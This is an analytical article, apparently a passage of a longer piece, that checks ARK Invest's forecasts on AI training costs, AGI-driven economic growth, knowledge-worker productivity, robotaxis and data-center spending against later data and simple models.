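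The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's total spending on computing, which also includes running its models, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the same source. ARK expects spending to rise. In a talk on Big Ideas 2026 published by Interactive Brokers, the speaker cited the Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper resource finds so many new uses that total demand increases. Software developers, for instance, use more tokens as coding models improve relative to their price.

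### Are these Wright's Law forecasts?

ARK's headline forecasts are yearly rates, which makes them look more like Moore's Law than Wright's Law. The difference matters to Winton, who wrote the article *Moore's Law Isn't Dead, It's Wrong*. ARK's podcast episode *Wright's Law* is about that article.

Downing's 2022 article is ARK's best answer because it includes the unit of output and the learning rate that Wright's Law requires. The unit is the performance of one 2014 Nvidia chip. Downing found that the cost per unit fell 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative output, or 48% a year since 2014, and forecast a drop from about $11,000 in 2014 to 5 cents in 2030. The 2024 report also plots hardware costs against cumulative output. By May 2026, a panellist at the Milken Institute (2026) was citing a fall of 54% per doubling for hardware and software combined. The panellist's firm models costs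 with Wright's Law, and the panellist's figures match ARK's.

The two laws are hard to tell apart from past data when output has grown at a steady exponential rate. Downing's declines of 37.5% per doubling and 48% a year are equivalent if output grew about 2.6-fold a year, and the chip data fit either one.

The forecasts differ for future years. Downing put the cost at $59 per unit in 2022, so reaching 5 cents by 2030 requires a fall of about 59% a year, faster than before. If the old yearly rate continued, the cost in 2030 would be 31 cents. At a constant learning rate, reaching 5 cents requires output to grow about 3.7-fold a year. The 5-cent forecast is a testable prediction based on Wright's Law.

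Epoch's data from November 2026, which allow a first check of the forecast, show that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity is a fair proxy for cumulative output because, when output grows this fast, most chips ever made are still running. With Downing's learning rate, this growth implies that costs fall 48% a year, so the forecast looks too bold. But Epoch's measure of capacity for running AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. That implies a 64% fall, which makes the forecast look too cautious. The result depends on which unit of output is counted, and Wright's Law doesn't specify one.

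Software fits the law even less well. More chips allow more experiments, which may lead to better algorithms, but this link is looser than the one between how many airplanes a factory has built and how well it builds them. A software improvement can also reach every chip already in use, as Downing noted in 2025, while an improvement to a factory doesn't change the airplanes it has already built.

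ARK also gives no error range, although its own data suggest a wide one. Across the four steps between the five chips in Downing's table, the cost per unit fell 54%, 70%, 61% and then 90%. Suppose each step is a random draw around a steady trend. With s as the spread of the past steps in logarithms, m as the number of past steps and n as the number of future ones, the typical forecast error is:

error = s · √(n + n²/m)

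The first term under the root accounts for random variation in future steps, and the second for the uncertainty of estimating the trend from so few past steps. Here s is about 0.71 and both m and n are 4, so the error is about 2.0, or a factor of 7.5 in either direction. The time trend gives 31 cents, so the range runs from 4 cents to $2.30, and there is roughly a two in three chance that the true cost falls inside it. ARK's 5 cents is within the range, near the bottom.

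## ARK's forecasts for economic growth, work and investment

ARK made its boldest forecast about the economy in the Twitter exchange of May 2022. Winton wrote that the new AGI dates implied a roughly 100-fold change in the present value of real GDP at a 10% discount rate. Wood replied that within 6 to 12 years, AGI breakthroughs could raise GDP growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50%. That window runs from 2028 to 2034, so it is too early to check the forecast.

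An economy doubles in about 2.6 years at 30% annual growth and in about 1.7 years at 50%. The replies that The Deep Dive collected were mostly jokes. One user asked for research on any country, or any planet, with growth like that. Another noted that hyperinflation also produces 30–50% growth if the figures aren't adjusted for prices. The best question came from Mike Regan, who asked how AGI would double all productivity every two years. Faster software doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting, so growth on this scale would probably also need machines that do most physical work.

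### Why a nearer date changes the sum so much

Present value is what future money is worth today. At a 10% discount rate, $100 that arrives in 20 years is worth about $15 now, and $100 that arrives in seven years is worth about $51. The present value of GDP adds up the output of every future year t, discounted in this way:

PV = Σ GDP(t) / 1.10^t

The table gives the present value over 30 years, in multiples of today's annual GDP. The calculation is based on GDP growing 3% a year until AGI arrives and much faster afterwards, with the wait for AGI dropping from 20 years to seven. That 65% cut is in line with the 60% to 70% Winton reported. These assumptions are illustrative and not Winton's own.

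| Growth after AGI | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 7 years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 18 | 193 | 11-fold |
| 50% a year | 32 | 2,970 | 92-fold |

A 100-fold change is about right if growth reaches the top of Wood's range. But in the 92-fold case, almost four-fifths of the present value comes from the last five years before the cutoff, when the economy would be thousands of times its present size. Without a cutoff, the sum is infinite because output grows faster than the discount rate. The 100-fold figure therefore depends at least as much on the assumed growth rate and cutoff as on the AGI date.

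### From 30–50% to about 7%

In January 2024, ARK Invest forecast that real global economic growth could accelerate to more than 7% over the next seven years, from an average of 3% over the past 125 years. The forecast has changed little since then, and Winton (2026) put it at 7.3% in *The Great Acceleration*, compared with 3.1% forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Winton and Wood describe the 2026 forecast differently. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a recorded talk, Winton said growth would average more than 7% over the second half of the decade. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, Wood said it would accelerate towards that range by 2030. Fast growth in 2030 alone could satisfy Wood's version, while Winton's depends on the average over all five years. If growth in 2026 matches the IMF's 3.1%, it must average 8% over the following four years to meet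 Winton's forecast. The 2024 forecast, read as an average, would require growth of 10% a year from 2027 to 2030 if growth ran at 3.1% from 2024 to 2026.

ARK's 7% growth forecast is strictly compatible with Wood's 2022 forecast of 30–50%. Wood's forecast depended on AGI, and the faster growth might not begin until 2034. The 7% forecast covers a period that ends in 2030 and draws on the other technologies ARK invests in as well as AI. Growth could stay at 3.1% through 2029 and still average 7% over the five years if it reached 24% in 2030.

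ARK never forecast 30–50% growth this decade in its published research. A month after the exchange, Summerlin (2022), in *Productivity Gains Could Propel The AI Software Market To $14 Trillion*, estimated for ARK that AI could add $56 trillion a year to what knowledge workers produce by 2030. World GDP was then about $100 trillion. If all of the gain counted as GDP, it would add less than six percentage points a year to growth. ARK Invest mentioned "unprecedented explosive growth" in its 2024 report, but listed it among possibilities for 2040.

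Neither Winton nor Wood mentioned the 2022 figure in their 2026 talks, though Wood called 7% conservative. ARK seems to have set the larger number aside but has not withdrawn it. Without an explanation, it is unclear whether ARK now expects AGI to matter less, come later, or take longer to spread.

### Winton's argument from history

Winton bases the 7% forecast on past jumps in growth. Winton's chart, which starts in 100,000 BC, shows average growth rising from 0.037% a year to 0.14%, 0.3%, 0.6% and then the modern 3%. Wood attributes the last jump to railroads, telephones, electricity and the internal combustion engine. Each rate is two to five times the one before, so a rise from 3% to 7% would fit the pattern.

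These averages span centuries or millennia, so they can't show that a jump takes five years. The 125 years of 3% growth also include the computer and the internet, neither of which produced another jump. In 2024, ARK Invest assumed that major technologies reduce growth during a period of investment before they raise productivity, which is hard to reconcile with a boom by 2030. That assumption was part of a chart of technologies since 1780, which is weak evidence because ARK had GPT-4 help choose the technologies and score their economic impact.

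Winton also says new technology raises growth by attracting investment, earning a better return on that investment, turning unpaid activity into paid services and freeing people's time. He expects investment alone to add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth over the next ten years.

Winton illustrates the other mechanisms with a household robot. In his example, an American homeowner pays about $2,600 a year for upkeep and does another $65,000 worth unpaid. A robot would raise the amount counted in GDP to about $62,000, and putting one in 80% of American homes over five years would lift growth from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. The arithmetic is correct, but half of the $62,000 comes from assuming that homeowners would spend half of their freed time in paid work. Much of the rest is housework that somebody was already doing, so GDP would rise far more than the amount of work done.

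### What AI does for workers

ARK raised its forecasts for knowledge workers' productivity while lowering its forecast for economic growth. In 2022, Summerlin expected AI to raise the average knowledge worker's productivity by nearly 140% in eight years. In 2023, ARK said AI could quadruple it by the end of the decade, as Hetzner reported. By 2024, ARK expected half of all knowledge workers to use AI software by 2030 and to become nine times as productive on average.

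Summerlin's estimates for individual jobs follow a simple rule. If AI takes over a share a of the tasks and the worker spends the freed time on the rest, output is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − a)

Under this rule, software developers, with half of their tasks automated, produce twice as much. Office and administrative staff, at 75%, produce four times as much, and lawyers, at 10%, produce 11% more. Producing nine times as much would require AI to do 89% of the job. The rule assumes that AI's share of the work takes no time, even to check.

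The ninefold figure is hard to reconcile with 7% growth. In ARK's 2030 scenario, companies spend $13 trillion a year on AI software and pay 10% of the productivity gain for it. If that price applies to all the software, the gain is worth $130 trillion a year, more than the entire world economy in 2022. Seven years of 7% growth would add only about $60 trillion. ARK noted that its estimate of AI's impact includes consumer benefits that GDP may not capture. Including them could explain part of the difference, but would also make the forecast harder to check.

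Summerlin had reached almost the same sales figure, $14 trillion, by assuming a gain of $56 trillion, of which companies would pay 25%. The forecast hardly changed between the two versions even though its inputs more than doubled or halved, so it is fair to question how much the inputs determined it.

Programmers offer the best early test because they took up AI before most other professions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. That matches Summerlin's forecast for developers four years early. A doubling is also exactly on pace for a fourfold gain between the end of 2022 and 2030, but slightly behind the pace for a ninefold gain from 2023, which would require output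 of about 2.6 times the starting level by now.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By Summerlin's rule, a developer would get a 30% gain from automating 23% of the job. Releases are closer than pull requests to what customers pay for, so they are the better measure for a forecast about economic growth. Developers can also easily multiply pull requests when management has set a target for output, for example by splitting a change in two.

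### The 2030 table and the robotaxis

The ninefold gain comes from a table in the 2024 report that sets out what ARK expected of each technology by 2030. Other entries include:

- The cost of training AI models falls more than 40,000-fold from 2023. (ARK's own rate of 75% a year gives only about 16,000-fold.)
- About 100 million robotaxis drive 13 trillion miles a year, at an average price of around 50 cents a mile.
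- Yearly sales of humanoid robots equal 10% of the human manufacturing workforce, and cheaper models handle a third of the chores in the homes that have them.
- Blood tests that catch many kinds of cancer early cut cancer deaths by 25% in some age groups.

ARK headed the column "ARK's 2030 Expectation of Progress", then described the contents underneath as possible outcomes that were not assured.

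The table's robotaxi forecast already looks far out of reach. In January 2026, Wood still described the market as just beginning and calculated that 140,000 autonomous vehicles would cover 1% of the miles driven in American cities. The forecast requires about 700 times that many worldwide within five years.

Soon after the merger of SpaceX and xAI, Wood conceded in an interview with Baselli, published as *Cathie Wood*, that "we were too aggressive on autonomous mobility." She added that ARK may have been too conservative about humanoid robots. She blamed the delay in autonomous mobility on the time Tesla had needed to perfect the technology, and said that regulation was now the obstacle.

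ARK rarely makes such admissions, but its 2026 forecast still has robotaxis creating $34 trillion of market value by 2030. ARK also named robotaxis as one of three drivers of growth above 7%, alongside factory robots and AI for knowledge workers. It has not lowered its growth forecast even though robotaxis are behind schedule.

### Market value and data centers

ARK's largest dollar figures are forecasts of company value, which is easy to confuse with sales. The Deep Dive reported ARK's 2022 forecast as an AI industry of $87 trillion by 2030. Yearly sales of that size would have equaled most of the world economy. The figure is almost certainly enterprise value, the total worth of the companies, because Summerlin arrived at more than $80 trillion of enterprise value that year. He started from $14 trillion in sales and a cash-flow margin of about 30%, which values the companies at roughly 20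 times their yearly cash flow.

The later headline figures are also market values, and they cover all of ARK's technologies. In 2023, Wood forecast growth from $13 trillion to $200 trillion by 2030. A year later, ARK Invest put the starting value at $19 trillion and the 2030 value at $220 trillion. The increase in the starting value was faster than the 40% a year ARK had forecast, but it is weak evidence for the forecast, because ARK decides which companies count as innovative and markets were rebounding from a bad 2022. By Winton's count, the value of innovative companies grew 20% a year over the five years to 2025, and he now expects it to grow 35% a year to 2030.

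ARK's forecast for data-center spending is easier to check, and it has been cautious. Wood expects spending to rise from about $500 billion a year to $1.4 trillion by 2030, though ForkLog later reported ARK's figure as $1.5 trillion. Reaching $1.4 trillion takes growth of 23% a year, slower than the 29% a year since ChatGPT's launch, and implies about $614 billion in 2026. Lloyds Bank's *Five charts showing why AI is here to stay* cites a forecast of about $580 billion from the research firm Gartner. S&P Global (2026) forecasts AI infrastructure revenue, which it counts differently. Its regional figures add up to $336 billion in 2025 and almost $1.2 trillion in 2030. That is growth of 28% a year, so ARK's forecast is not out of line with others.

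The large technology companies plan to increase their capital spending in 2026 much faster than these rates. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in total, based on the sum of the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

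ARK's figures cover servers, networking and storage for every buyer in the world, according to Interactive Brokers. The companies' figures cover only their own spending, but include buildings, power equipment and, for Amazon, warehouses. Even so, the companies' plans imply that spending in 2026 will exceed ARK's path. The four companies are adding $330 billion, while ARK's path requires an increase of only $114 billion over 2025. Equipment spending would reach that path if it made up just over a third of the companies' increase and other buyers didn't cut back. Sales forecasts for Nvidia also suggest that spending will exceed the path. According to ForkLog, analysts expected the company's sales to rise from $216 billion to $350 billion in 2026.

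This success gives little support to the growth forecast, though. Wood puts the world economy at about $130 trillion, so an extra $330 billion of investment is about 0.25% of it. That is one of the largest spending increases in corporate history, but only about an eighth of the 1.9 percentage points a year that Winton's forecast needs from investment. Other companies are also investing, and data centers may add more to output once they are running.
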